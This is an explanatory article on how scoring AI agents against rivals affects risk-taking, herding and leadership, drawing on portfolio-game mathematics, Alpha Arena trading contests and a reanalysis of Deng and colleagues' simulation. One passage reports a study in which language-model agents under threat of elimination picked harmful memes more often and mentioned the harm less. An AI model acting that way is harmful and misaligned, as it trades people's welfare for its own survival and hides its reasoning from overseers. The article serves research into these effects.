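# Relative-performance scoring, risk-taking and herding among competing AI agents

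## Scoring agents against one another: the rules and the three questions

Relative-performance scoring is any rule that bases an agent's score or reward on how its result compares with its competitors' results, whereas absolute scoring uses only the agent's own result. Fund managers, sales staff and athletes have long worked under relative rules, and AI agents (programs that choose and carry out actions with little human approval) now often do too.

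Scoring agents against one another may have side effects. *Relative wealth concerns with partial information and heterogeneous priors* (Deng, Su and Zhou, 2020) simulated investors who cared partly about beating the group's average. The investors took larger positions than they would have without the comparison, and the one with the most accurate starting belief was likely to "lead the herd". For AI agents, this raises three questions: whether relative scoring makes them take more risk, whether it makes them act alike, and whether the best-informed agent sets the direction.

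A public contest, Alpha Arena, shows how AI agents come to face such comparisons. In October 2025 the startup Nof1 gave six large language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives without human intervention. All six received the same instructions and the same kind of market data. When the contest ended in early November, Qwen3 Max was first with $12,231 and GPT-5 was last with $4,126, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. Spectators saw the models ranked against one another, but each model's only goal was to maximize its own profit and loss, according to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. Nof1 then ran eight models through four more contests in US technology stocks, and in one of these the models knew how their rivals were doing, as ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported.

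An agent can't respond to a ranking that only spectators see, but the ranking can change behavior once it is included in the agent's instructions or used to set its training reward or decide which agents to keep.

### The main scoring rules

Mathematical finance mostly uses a rule that subtracts part of the group's average from each agent's own result. Lacker and Zariphopoulou (2017), in *Mean field and n-agent games for optimal investment under relative performance criteria*, write it for fund managers as

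score = X − θ × X̄

where X is the manager's final wealth, X̄ is the average final wealth of all the managers, and θ is the competition weight, a number from 0 to 1. They also write the same score as (1 − θ) × X + θ × (X − X̄), which makes the weight easier to read. At θ = 0.3, the score is 70 percent own wealth and 30 percent lead over the average. At θ = 0 the comparison disappears. *Partial Information in a Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection Game* (2023) uses the same subtraction with a different treatment of risk.

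The average includes the agent itself, which matters in small groups. With three agents and θ = 0.5, an extra dollar of wealth for one agent raises the average by 33 cents and that agent's score by 83 cents. Lacker and Zariphopoulou note that a version averaging only the other agents converts directly into this one.

Other rules ignore the size of the gaps between agents' results. A rank rule counts only their order. A top prize rewards only the agent in first place, and elimination penalizes only the agent in last place. The table applies each rule to four invented agents whose average result is 100.

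| Agent | Own result | Score at θ = 0.5 | Score at θ = 1 | Rank | Top prize | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130 | 80 | 30 | 1 | wins | stays |
| B | 110 | 60 | 10 | 2 | nothing | stays |
| C | 100 | 50 | 0 | 3 | nothing | stays |
| D | 60 | 10 | −40 | 4 | nothing | leaves |

If B had finished 19 points higher, on 129, its score at θ = 0.5 would have risen from 60 to about 77, and every other agent's would have fallen by about 2. The last three columns, which use rank rules, would not have changed, though two more points would have put B in first place.

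Removing the lowest-ranked agent differs from removing any agent that misses a fixed target, because a lowest-place rule lets an agent survive a terrible result if a rival does worse. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *MemeEconomy*, tested a fixed target, which is absolute scoring with a severe penalty. They had language-model agents pick internet memes to post in a simulated market, and in one condition told them that their survival depended on hitting the target. Under that threat, the ten models chose harmful memes more often, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. The researchers attribute the increase more to the elimination rule than to the reward or the threatening language. The experiment is therefore evidence about the threat of removal, but it does not show what comparison with rivals adds.

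AI agents are scored under all of these rules. In training, some widely used methods generate several answers to one prompt and score each against the group's average, while others run a population of agents and overwrite the weakest with copies of the strongest. Leaderboards use ranking. On the public site Arena, people vote between models' answers, and the votes determine the models' order. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that the site was still adding new models to its ranking of agents in October 2026. Trading contests such as Alpha Arena rank agents by profit, and most of the attention goes to first place. Forecasting tournaments rank entrants by the accuracy of the probabilities they give to future events, and often pay prizes to the leaders. A company that tries several agents and drops the worst is using elimination, whether or not it tells the agents.

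### The vocabulary of an investment game

Most exact results about relative scoring come from models in which agents divide money between a safe asset and a risky asset, whose price moves unpredictably. The risky asset's return rate is its average growth rate, and its volatility is the typical size of the random swings around that average. A position is the amount an agent commits to the risky asset. An agent with a negative position profits if the price falls.

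Suppose an agent holds a $100 position in an asset with a return rate of 5 percent a year and a volatility of 15 percent. After a year it can expect to gain $5, give or take about $15. Doubling the position doubles both dollar amounts.

Whether the position is worth holding depends on the agent's utility, a number that expresses how good an outcome is for it. Lacker and Zariphopoulou, like Deng and colleagues, use the utility −exp(−score/δ), where δ is the agent's risk tolerance. The curve flattens as the score rises, so a loss lowers utility more than an equal gain raises it. When results follow a bell curve, a gamble is worth its average gain minus its variance (the square of the typical swing) divided by 2δ. The $100 position has a variance of 225. An agent with a risk tolerance of 45 values it as highly as a certain $2.50. An agent with a risk tolerance of 22.5 values it at zero and does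 best with $50, because halving the position halves the average gain but cuts the variance to a quarter. Agents with higher risk tolerance therefore take larger positions, even before anyone compares results.

In practice nobody knows the true return rate, and in Deng and colleagues' model investors must estimate it from prices. Each investor starts with a prior, a belief about the rate before seeing any data, which has a center and a degree of certainty. In one experiment, three investors hold priors centered on the true rate of 5 percent. One is certain of it, while the others' priors have spreads of 5 and 10 percentage points. The "most accurate" investor here is the most certain one, since all three priors have the correct center.

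When an agent's score depends on other agents' results, its best position depends on what they do. The solution in these models is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. A proof that an equilibrium exists does not show that real agents, human or artificial, would reach it.

### Measuring risk, herding and leadership

Position size is the most direct measure of risk, because the agent chooses it. Positions can be negative, so Deng and colleagues average their absolute values over time. In live trading, leverage (borrowing money to enlarge a position) can also be used to measure risk. The University of Hong Kong (HKU) followed AI models through six weeks of live trading. DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were among the heavier borrowers, and their accounts also fell further from their peaks, while GPT-5.4 kept its exposure low.

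The variance of results is a second measure, but it depends on both the agent's choice and the market's behavior. It has to be calculated from the agent's own result, not its relative score. An agent that exactly copies the group's average position has a constant relative score at θ = 1, however much its own wealth varies. If risk were measured from relative scores, a group of identical agents would therefore appear to take no risk, even if they were all taking extreme risks.

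Herding means that agents' actions move together. It can be measured as the correlation between agents' positions over time, or as the share of decisions in which two agents pick the same option, compared with the share expected by chance. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) compares the daily results of every pair of agents that staked money. Results are convenient to compare, but two agents can earn similar returns from quite different trades.

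Authors use the word "herding" for several things. Deng and colleagues use "herd effect" to mean that investors trade more aggressively when they care about relative wealth. This is a finding about risk, since the correlation between positions does not change if every agent doubles its position. *Social herding in mean field games* (2023) sets a stricter test, under which players herd when their actions no longer depend on their private information. *Phase coexistence in a forecasting game* uses a coefficient that rises when forecasts are closer to one another than to the outcome, and refers to earlier findings that financial analysts' forecasts matched one another five to ten times more closely than they matched the outcome.

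Leadership is the hardest to measure. It can mean that an agent holds the largest position, that its action or belief changes what the others do, or that it moves first and the others copy it. An agent can hold the largest position even when no other agent's decision depends on it. In the simulation by Deng and colleagues, the most certain of the three investors also has the highest risk tolerance, so the size of its position alone cannot show that it leads because of accurate information. A better test changes only one agent's prior and records how far the other agents' positions shift. Showing copying also requires the order of moves and a way for the followers to see the leader act.

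### Three causes of herding

If ten trading agents all buy the same stock in the same week, the cause could be the scoring rule, imitation or a shared source.

An agent whose score subtracts a share of the group's average wealth in effect owes that share, an interpretation Lacker and Zariphopoulou use in their proofs. If the other agents hold a stock and it rises, the debt grows, so the natural protection is to own the same stock. Agents don't have to watch each other trade, as long as they can anticipate what the others will hold. *Social herding in mean field games* gives a related example of herding caused by a reward alone, although it rewards players for being with the crowd and doesn't compare their results. Players ignore their private information entirely when the pull of the crowd is strong and use it when the pull is weak. In between, the outcome can depend on where the crowd started.

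Agents can have reason to imitate one another even without relative scoring, because other agents' actions carry information and copying can take less effort than research. *Phase coexistence in a forecasting game* models forecasters who either seek information themselves or follow other forecasters. When there are few followers, they are right more often than the information seekers because they pool what others have learned. This gives more agents a reason to follow, and the model reaches its Nash equilibrium only when about 98 percent of them do.

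A shared source can make agents behave alike even when they don't react to one another. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, agents running on the same model, Opus 5.5, were told to use a simple equal-weight formula. The returns of the seven that played every round averaged 23.3 percent and typically differed by only 0.9 percentage points. The spread grew to 5.8 points when eight agents on that model had to use a machine-learning method that leaves more choices open. The shared source can also be something other than the language model. *When Agents Trade* (2025), which compares trading agents in live markets, found that the design of the agent around the model accounted for more of the variation in outcomes than the model did. But sharing one source doesn't guarantee similar behavior. The six models in Alpha Arena had a common prompt, yet Nof1 saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost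 never bet on falling prices, while Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so often.

| Cause | Must agents see each other's actions? | Does the herding survive under absolute scoring? |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | No, if they can anticipate them | No |
| Imitation | Yes | Yes |
| Shared source | No | Yes |

Risk managers tend to group these problems together. A survey of trading agents by Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, classes herding, collusion and simultaneous failure all as systemic risk. But the problems need different remedies. Changing the score doesn't stop ten copies of one model from behaving alike, and mixing models does little if every agent can see the current leader's trades.

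### The comparison that isolates the scoring rule

An experimenter could isolate the effect of the scoring rule by running the same agents on the same task under both absolute and relative scoring, then comparing their positions and correlations. Similarity from a shared source appears in both conditions, so it cancels out. Ordinary imitation also cancels out if the agents see the same information about their rivals in both conditions. Relative scoring may also make agents copy each other more, which the experimenter could detect by repeating both conditions with rivals' actions hidden.

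Language-model agents add some practical requirements. Nof1 found its models highly sensitive to seemingly trivial prompt changes, so the comparison prompt should replace the sentence announcing a relative score with a neutral one of similar length and tone. Ren and colleagues point out that such agents may decide differently on identical inputs, which makes single runs close to worthless. The set of competitors also has to stay fixed, because results can depend on the opponents. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4's average win fell from 413 to 130 when it played other models instead of copies of itself.

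Asking the agents why they acted cannot replace the comparison. In the meme experiment, GPT-5.1 chose harmful memes 39 percent of the time without the threat of removal and 61 percent of the time with it. The share of those choices in which it mentioned any harm fell from 100 percent without the threat to 43 percent with it.

Alpha Arena's second round came close to this design. The same eight models traded in a baseline contest and in one that showed them their rivals' account values and ranks in real time. Grok 4.20 gained 34.59 percent in the contest with visible rivals, against 12.11 percent across all four contests, and traded far less than Qwen did there. According to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), the experiment cannot show whether Grok held back because it saw the rankings or because of market conditions. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*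 (2026) classes Alpha Arena as a tournament rather than a measurement program. Even a longer run would have tested the effect of seeing a ranking, not of being rewarded according to it.

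## The investment game with a known return: why comparison with the average raises risk

In the simplest investment game, every agent can invest in the same risky asset and knows its true return rate and volatility, so better information can't explain any change in their behavior. Espinosa and Touzi introduced the version with any number of agents in *Optimal investment under relative performance concerns* (2010), published in *Mathematical Finance* in 2015. Lacker and Zariphopoulou then found an exact formula for agents who differ in both risk tolerance and competition weight.

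### Deriving the equilibrium

Each agent i invests p_i dollars in the risky asset and keeps the rest in a safe asset that pays no interest. The risky asset has return rate μ and volatility σ, and the agents' trades don't move its price. Agent i's score follows the subtraction rule introduced earlier, with competition weight θ_i, and its utility is exponential with risk tolerance δ_i.

Without comparison, a position p gains μp on average and has a variance of σ²p², so it is worth μp − σ²p²/(2δ) to the agent. This value is highest at

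p = δ × μ/σ²

In the earlier example μ/σ² is about 2.2, which is why an agent with a risk tolerance of 45 holds $100.

With comparison, the score no longer moves one for one with the agent's wealth. If the asset rises by 10 percent, the agent gains 0.1 × p_i, but the amount subtracted from its score grows by 0.1 × θ_i × p̄, where p̄ is the average position. The score moves like the wealth of a lone investor with a position of p_i − θ_i × p̄, which is the agent's net exposure. A lone investor would want δ_i × μ/σ², so the agent chooses p_i to satisfy

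p_i − θ_i × p̄ = δ_i × μ/σ²

The agent's own position is part of the average, but this only changes how much it must adjust that position to reach the net exposure it wants. Starting wealth doesn't matter, because an agent with exponential utility is equally willing to take a $100 gamble whether it is rich or poor.

Averaging this equation over the whole group gives

p̄ × (1 − mean θ) = mean δ × μ/σ²

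and substituting that average into each agent's own equation gives Lacker and Zariphopoulou's formula:

p_i = (μ/σ²) × (δ_i + θ_i × mean δ / (1 − mean θ))

The first term is the position the agent would hold alone, and the second is what comparison adds. Lacker and Zariphopoulou give a longer proof, in which they fix the rivals' strategies, solve one agent's problem through time, and then look for strategies that are all best responses to one another. They show that only one equilibrium has positions that stay constant over time.

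The formula keeps the same two terms when agents are unsure of the market's return and volatility and plan for the worst case, according to *Robust Nash Equilibria in Competitive Investment and Consumption Games with Relative Performance* (2026). A higher competition weight still raises their positions, provided the worst-case values stay fixed. *Portfolio selection under Partial Information and relative performance concerns* finds that comparison also makes agents more aggressive when they have to estimate a hidden return rate, though less so than when the rate is known.

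### How agents push one another up

Suppose a large group of identical agents all have a risk tolerance of 45 and a competition weight θ of 0.5. Alone, each would hold $100 of the asset. Adding the comparison to their scores in effect gives each agent a short position equal to half the average holding, or $50, so each buys $50 more to offset it. But every agent does this, so the average rises to $150 and the short position to $75. Holdings then rise to $175 and $187.50, and eventually settle at $200. In general, identical agents end up holding their solo position divided by 1 − θ. The rounds only illustrate the arithmetic, since agents who can work out the equilibrium would go straight to $200.

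Espinosa and Touzi reach the same result with a shortcut. Identical agents finish with identical wealth, so subtracting θ times the average leaves 1 − θ times each agent's own wealth. Each agent then behaves like a lone investor whose risk tolerance is δ/(1 − θ), which is 90 in this example.

The agents gain nothing from the larger positions. Each one's net exposure is $200 minus half of $200, or $100, so its score has the same average gain of $5 and the same typical swing of $15 as before. The $200 investment now gains $10 on average, with a typical swing of $30. An owner who also has a risk tolerance of 45 would value it at 10 − 900/90, which is zero. The comparison therefore removes the whole benefit of investing, and at any weight above 0.5 this owner would be better off with no risky investment.

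No agent does better by cutting its position alone. If one returns to $100 while the others stay at $200, its net exposure falls to roughly zero, so its score barely moves with the asset and gains almost nothing on average. The agent values the $200 position at $2.50, so it stays at $200.

### Three unequal agents

The table applies the formula to three agents with different risk tolerances and competition weights. Positions are in units of μ/σ².

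| Agent | Risk tolerance δ | Competition weight θ | Position alone | Added by comparison | Equilibrium position | Multiple of position alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.95 | 2.95 | 1.48 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.38 | 5.38 | 1.79 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.95 | 5.95 | 1.19 |

The mean risk tolerance is 3.33 and the mean competition weight is 0.3, so the average position is 3.33/0.7, or about 4.76. Agents 1 and 3 each add a fifth of this average, and agent 2 adds half. Although agents 1 and 3 add the same amount, the increase is proportionally much larger for the cautious agent 1 than for the bold agent 3.

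Each agent's characteristics also affect its rivals' positions. If agent 2 had a competition weight of only 0.2, agents 1 and 3 would hold 2.83 and 5.83. If agent 3's risk tolerance rose from 5 to 8, agent 1's position would rise to 3.24 and agent 2's to 6.10, although their own characteristics had not changed and nobody had learned anything about the asset. A bold agent can therefore lead others to change their positions without being better informed. An agent with a competition weight of zero would not follow, since its position depends only on its own risk tolerance.

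Holding the largest position is also a poor sign of high risk tolerance. With a weight of 0.8, agent 2 would hold 7.44 and agent 3 only 6.11, even though agent 3 tolerates more risk.

### Larger positions without smaller gaps

In this game, the scoring rule makes all positions grow together. If the agents have the same weight, this narrows the relative gaps between them but not the dollar gaps. At a weight of 0.5, comparison adds 3.33 to every position, so the three agents hold 5.33, 6.33 and 8.33. The gaps are still 1 and 2, as they were without comparison, but agent 3 now holds 1.56 times as much as agent 1 instead of 2.5 times. At a weight of 0.9, the positions would be 32, 33 and 35, which are close in percentage terms but just as far apart in dollars.

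The correlation between agents' returns would not reveal the change, because with one risky asset and constant positions, their returns are perfectly correlated even without comparison.

The gaps shrink a little if each agent compares itself with the average of the others, as in Espinosa and Touzi's version. At a weight of 0.5, their formula gives the three agents positions of 5.6, 6.4 and 8. The boldest agent's comparison group now takes less risk than the most cautious agent's, which brings their positions closer together. The total is the same in both versions, and the difference between the versions disappears in a large group.

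### When the competition weight approaches 1

For identical agents, the multiple 1/(1 − θ) is 2 at a weight of 0.5, 5 at 0.8, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. There is no equilibrium when the mean weight reaches 1, because every agent then cares only about its lead. Each wants to hold more than the average by an amount that depends on its risk tolerance, and they can't all be above average.

One fully competitive agent isn't enough to cause this, because the formula depends on the mean, but a group of them can push a mildly competitive agent far above its solo position. Espinosa and Touzi analyzed the case of one agent with a weight below 1 whose rivals all have a weight of exactly 1, and called the outcome the "impact of surrounding 'stupidity'". By their formula, an agent with a weight of 0.1 holds 2.1 times its solo position against nine such rivals and 12 times against 99.

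The model has no borrowing limits, but in practice a lender or an exchange would cap these positions long before they reached such multiples. The extreme numbers therefore show the direction of the pressure, and that it increases faster than the weight does.

Espinosa and Touzi also found that both the average growth and the volatility of the group's total wealth increase with the competition weight, and they concluded that comparison "encourages financial bubbles". The model can't support that conclusion, because a bubble requires purchases to push up the price, and in this model the agents' trades don't affect the price.

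### When rivals hold different assets

The additional position is a hedge against what the rivals own, so it should depend on whether the agent's own asset can serve as one. Espinosa and Touzi tested this by giving each agent in a large group a separate asset. With identical agents and equally attractive assets, the multiple becomes

1 / (1 − θ × correlation)

where the correlation is between the returns of any two assets. At a competition weight of 0.5, perfectly correlated assets double the position, a correlation of 0.5 raises it by a third, and independent assets leave it unchanged. Agents who are all scored against one another but work on unrelated bets would, in this model, take no more risk than they would alone.

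Hedging against a rival can also lead an agent to bet against a stock that it expects to do well. *Predictable Relative Forward Performance Processes* (Liang, Strub and Wang, 2023) shows this in a game between two agents who each trade their own stock and rebalance at fixed intervals. It happens when the rival's stock is correlated with the agent's own but has a poor expected return. The rival bets on a fall, and the agent partly copies that bet to protect its relative score. In very large groups, comparison always increases risky investment when stocks in general offer positive expected returns.

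So comparison moves each agent's exposure closer to its rivals'. This raises risk in the basic game because all the agents know the same return rate and bet in the same direction.

### When risk tolerance depends on wealth

Lacker and Zariphopoulou also solve the game for power utility, under which risk tolerance is proportional to wealth instead of independent of it. Here an agent chooses what share of its wealth to invest, and the comparison is a ratio: the agent's final wealth divided by the group's average raised to the power θ. The average is a geometric one, which multiplies the agents' wealth together and takes the n-th root. With one shared asset, the equilibrium share is

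f_i = (μ/σ²) × (δ_i − θ_i × (δ_i − 1) × mean δ / (1 + mean of θ(δ − 1)))

where δ is now risk tolerance relative to wealth. The sign of the comparison term depends on whether δ is above or below 1. For identical agents, the shares in units of μ/σ² are:

| Relative risk tolerance δ | No comparison | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |

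Comparison makes cautious agents invest more than they would alone and bold agents invest less. It has no effect at δ = 1 (logarithmic utility). *Optimal consumption and investment under relative performance criteria with Epstein-Zin utility* (2024) finds the same turning point with a more general utility that separates attitudes to risk from preferences about when to spend.

Basak and Makarov (2013), in *Competition among Portfolio Managers and Asset Specialization*, explain the reversal with a game between two fund managers. When one manager takes more risk, the other's relative return becomes more volatile. The second manager can respond by buying more of a correlated stock, which steadies the relative return, or by buying less, which steadies their own wealth. Managers with δ below 1 buy more, while those with δ above 1 buy less. Basak and Makarov include both types because earlier research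 found that fund managers' attitudes to risk vary widely.

Comparison by ratio makes the agents' investments more alike. At θ = 1 they all invest the same share, even if their risk tolerances differ. At lower weights, if all agents have the same θ, the gaps between their shares shrink but don't close. For example, two agents with relative risk tolerances of 0.5 and 2 would invest shares of 0.5 and 2 alone, but 0.78 and 1.44 at θ = 0.5. Comparison by ratio can also lower the risk agents take, whereas subtraction with exponential utility raises their risk and can leave the dollar gaps unchanged.

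This model uses both power utility and the ratio, so it is hard to tell which causes the reversal. Souganidis and Zariphopoulou (2026), in *On the optimal portfolio problem with partial information and related mean field games*, keep the subtraction but allow a wide range of utilities. In a very large group with a common weight θ, each agent's position has two parts. The first is the position of a lone investor whose wealth is smaller by θ times the group's average wealth. The second is θ/(1 − θ) times the average of these lone-investor positions across the group.

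If risk tolerance doesn't depend on wealth, the first part is the agent's usual position and the second adds to it. If risk tolerance rises with wealth, the reduced wealth makes the agent more cautious, which counteracts the second part. The two effects roughly cancel for identical agents whose risk tolerance is nearly proportional to wealth. At θ = 0.5, the first part is half of each agent's usual position, because the agent acts like a lone investor with half its wealth, and the second part doubles that back to the usual size. Subtracting the average therefore raises risk only if the agents stay about as willing to gamble when the subtraction lowers their score.

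### Why the boldest agent may not hold the most

In ordinary portfolio theory, a more risk-tolerant investor invests more in risky assets. Basak and Makarov show that competition can reverse this for a manager whose stock has a much lower average return above the safe rate, per unit of volatility, than the rival's. Lacker and Zariphopoulou likewise find that an agent's investment can fall as its risk tolerance rises.

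Suppose the rival has a relative risk tolerance of 1 and a stock with twice the return rate of the manager's own. The two stocks are equally volatile and have a correlation of 0.9, and the manager's competition weight is 0.8. In units of μ/σ² for its own stock, Basak and Makarov's formula gives the manager the following positions:

| Manager's relative risk tolerance δ | Position alone | Position with competition |
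|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.33 |

Because the rival holds a large position, the manager's relative return varies widely unless its own portfolio moves with the rival's. The less risk the manager can tolerate, the more it benefits from tracking the rival, even if it has to use an inferior stock to do so. The most risk-averse of these three managers therefore takes the largest position, and an observer who ranked them by position size would mistake it for the least risk-averse.

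Competition can also give managers a reason to trade different stocks. Basak and Makarov compare a market in which two managers each trade only one stock, different from the other's, with a market in which both managers can trade both stocks. Two managers with high risk tolerance can both be better off if they agree not to trade each other's stock, even though they lose the benefit of diversification. When both have low risk tolerance, diversification matters more to them and they tend to prefer access to both stocks. Such an agreement can leave the managers' clients, who care only about their own wealth, worse off if the managers care a lot about beating each other.

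## The investment game with a hidden return: does the most accurate agent lead?

Deng and colleagues hide the return rate, which agents knew in the games above, and give the agents priors of unequal accuracy. Their finding that comparison increases risk holds, but hiding the return contributes little to the increase, since the known-return formula predicts almost the same increases. Their simulation doesn't support the claim that the agent with the most accurate prior leads the herd, because in one of the two simulated markets a worse-informed rival held a larger position.

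The figures below come from the 2020 preprint. When Deng and colleagues published the paper in the *SIAM Journal on Financial Mathematics* in 2024, they cut the sentence about a herd effect from the abstract but kept the one about the leader.

### Estimating a return that nobody can see

Agents see every price and know the volatility, but they can't tell how much of a rise came from the return rate and how much from luck.

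Suppose the return rate is constant, the volatility is 15 percent, and an agent's prior is centered on 5 percent with a spread of 10 percentage points. If the price grows at an annual rate of 25 percent for six months, Bayes' rule gives that record a weight of only 18 percent, so the agent's estimate rises from 5 to 8.6 percent. An agent who started out certain of 5 percent would still believe 5 percent. Six months of prices are too noisy to override a confident prior, so in this example a difference in priors would matter for the whole six months.

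In Deng and colleagues' markets, the hidden rate also moves. In the market they call linear, it tends back toward a long-run level, and any gap from that level halves in about a month. Agents know this rule and track the rate with a Kalman filter, a standard method for following a moving quantity through noisy data. At each step, an agent predicts the price change, sees the actual one, and shifts its estimate by a multiple of the surprise:

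multiple = (V + c)/σ²

Here V is the variance of the agent's current estimate, and c measures how much shocks to the price and the return rate move together. If c were zero, an unexpected price rise would always raise the estimate, and most for the least certain agent. The simulation sets c at −0.036, because price shocks and return-rate shocks have a correlation of −0.8. An agent that knows the starting rate exactly (V = 0) therefore has a multiple of −1.6. When the price unexpectedly rises by 1 percent, this agent lowers its estimate by 1.6 percentage points.

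Knowing the starting rate helps an agent only briefly in the linear market, because the rate keeps changing and no agent observes the changes. With these parameters, the filter brings every agent's uncertainty to a spread of about 5 points. Agents who start with spreads of 0, 5 and 10 points have spreads of 4.9, 5.0 and 5.3 points after three months, halfway through the simulated game. Differences between their estimates fade more slowly, halving every five or six weeks.

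In the nonlinear market, the return rate depends on the square root of a hidden variable, and deviations from the long-run level take about eight months to halve. Early differences between agents can therefore last longer. The Kalman filter doesn't apply here, so Deng and colleagues train a neural network to estimate the rate.

### From estimates to positions

Each agent's problem combines two equations. One runs forward in time and tracks the agent's wealth as it trades. The other runs backward from the end date, when the agent will in effect owe a share of its rivals' wealth, and gives the value of that debt today and the trades that hedge it. The agent's position is this hedge plus an amount proportional to its risk tolerance and its estimate of the return. The hedge also protects the agent against future changes in its own estimate.

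An agent's debt depends on its rivals' final wealth, which depends on their positions. Those positions include hedges against this agent's wealth, so all the agents' equations have to be solved together.

Deng and colleagues prove that there is exactly one solution if the estimated return stays within fixed bounds and every competition weight is below e^(−1/2), or about 0.6. They show that over a short period, each round of recalculating the agents' plans brings any two candidate solutions closer together, and then they join short periods to cover a long one. The weights have to be moderate because each agent's plan affects the others' debts, and at high weights this feedback could keep the candidate solutions from converging.

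The limit of 0.6 belongs to the method of proof and doesn't mark a change in behavior. A simpler argument from the known-return game covers higher weights too. An agent can cancel its debt by holding θ times the group's average position, and can then invest as if it were alone. This still works when the return is hidden, as long as the agent can work out what its rivals will hold, because they all trade the same asset. If s_i is the position that agent i would take alone, given its own beliefs, the equilibrium position is

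p_i = s_i + θ_i × mean s/(1 − mean θ)

This has a solution whenever the mean weight is below 1. If all agents have the same prior, their solo positions are proportional to their risk tolerances. Comparison then multiplies each agent's position by the same factor as in the known-return game, whatever the market does.

Deng and colleagues compute the positions with neural networks in two stages. In the first stage, they train a network to estimate the hidden rate from the price history and the agent's starting belief, using simulated examples in which the true rate is known. They average three such networks. In the second stage, another network takes the agents' estimates, the price and the time, and produces the hedges. They simulate everyone's wealth to the end date and adjust this network until the hedges match the debts that fall due. The second stage took about eight minutes on a laptop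 in one case.

In the linear market with equal priors, where a conventional solution was available for comparison, the networks' starting positions differed from it by up to about 4 percent. The networks are only a tool for solving the equations and are not the competing agents. No agent in the simulation learns by trial and error how to beat its rivals.

### The increase in risk matches the known-return formula

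The simulation lets the three unequal agents from the earlier table trade for half a year. Deng and colleagues average the absolute size of each agent's position over time and over 64 simulated price paths, once with comparison and once without. The table shows the average with comparison divided by the average without it, for the case where all three agents know the exact starting rate.

| Market | Starting return rate | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
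|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-return formula | any | 1.48 | 1.79 | 1.19 |
| Linear | 2% | 1.40 | 1.70 | 1.13 |
| Linear | 5% | 1.49 | 1.81 | 1.20 |
| Linear | 10% | 1.41 | 1.71 | 1.14 |
| Nonlinear | 2% | 1.35 | 1.64 | 1.09 |
| Nonlinear | 5% | 1.47 | 1.79 | 1.19 |
| Nonlinear | 10% | 1.44 | 1.75 | 1.16 |

At a starting rate of 5 percent, the simulated factors are within about 1 percent of the formula. In the other rows they are up to about 8 percent too low. The factors should be identical in every row, so these gaps must come from the simulation. Within each row, the factors for all three agents are off by nearly the same proportion, as they would be if the runs with and without comparison used different random price paths.

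The same noise probably explains an odd result for the Sharpe ratio, which is an investment's average gain divided by its typical swing. In the linear market, comparison roughly halved all three agents' Sharpe ratios when the return started at 5 percent, but raised them by about 60 percent when it started at 10 percent. Deng and colleagues leave the question of when each outcome occurs to future research. But with equal priors, comparison only scales up each agent's positions, which increases gains and swings by the same factor and leaves the Sharpe ratio unchanged.

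Hiding the return rate makes the agents more cautious. Without comparison, their average positions were 17 to 44 percent smaller than when they could see the rate, because estimates based on noisy prices are less extreme than the rate itself. Comparison multiplies positions by the same factor whether or not the rate is hidden, so it adds fewer dollars to these smaller positions. This may be why *Portfolio selection under Partial Information and relative performance concerns* describes the effect of comparison as "mitigated by partial information".

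### What happened when the priors differed

To test the role of information, Deng and colleagues left Agent 3 certain of the 5 percent starting rate but drew the starting estimates of Agents 1 and 2 at random around it. In the linear market, the estimates had spreads of 5 and 10 points. (A caption in the preprint labels these figures as variances, which would make the spreads 22 and 32 points.) In the nonlinear market, the estimates came from ranges 5 and 10 points wide. Each table cell shows an agent's average absolute position alone, then with comparison, then the factor between them.

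| Market and priors | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, equal | 4.32 → 6.44 (1.49) | 6.47 → 11.72 (1.81) | 10.79 → 12.98 (1.20) |
| Linear, unequal | 4.26 → 6.65 (1.56) | 6.69 → 12.40 (1.85) | 10.58 → 13.35 (1.26) |
| Nonlinear, equal | 3.74 → 5.51 (1.47) | 5.61 → 10.04 (1.79) | 9.33 → 11.10 (1.19) |
| Nonlinear, unequal | 5.00 → 7.40 (1.48) | 7.58 → 13.43 (1.77) | 8.92 → 12.04 (1.35) |

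Deng and colleagues base the leadership claim on the factors, which they say are larger in both markets when priors are unequal. They conclude that "Agent 1 and Agent 2 follow the strategy of Agent 3", the agent with the most aggressive strategy and the most accurate prior.

However, Agent 2's factor falls slightly in the nonlinear market, and the increases for Agents 1 and 2 are all below 5 percent, which is less than the simulation error in the equal-prior runs. Agent 3's results also show signs of noise. When Agent 3 isn't compared with its rivals, its task is the same in the equal and unequal cases, because its prior doesn't change and its rivals don't affect it. Yet its average solo position differs between the two cases by 2 percent in the linear market and 4 percent in the nonlinear one. These differences alone account for more than a third of the rise in Agent 3's factor in each market.

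As another check, the equilibrium formula gives maximum factors of 1.48, 1.77 and 1.19 for the three agents when applied to the linear market's solo positions, practically the same as with equal priors. The reported factors are all about 5 percent higher, which again looks like a difference between sets of price paths. In the nonlinear market, the maximum factors are 1.41, 1.68 and 1.23. Agent 3's factor can therefore rise a little, but only because its solo position is now smaller relative to those of its rivals, so they pull its position up more.

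Agent 3 also has the highest risk tolerance, and it holds the largest position even with equal priors. Dividing the solo positions by risk tolerance (2, 3 and 5) removes this advantage:

| Solo position per unit of risk tolerance | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, unequal priors | 2.13 | 2.23 | 2.12 |
| Nonlinear, unequal priors | 2.50 | 2.53 | 1.78 |

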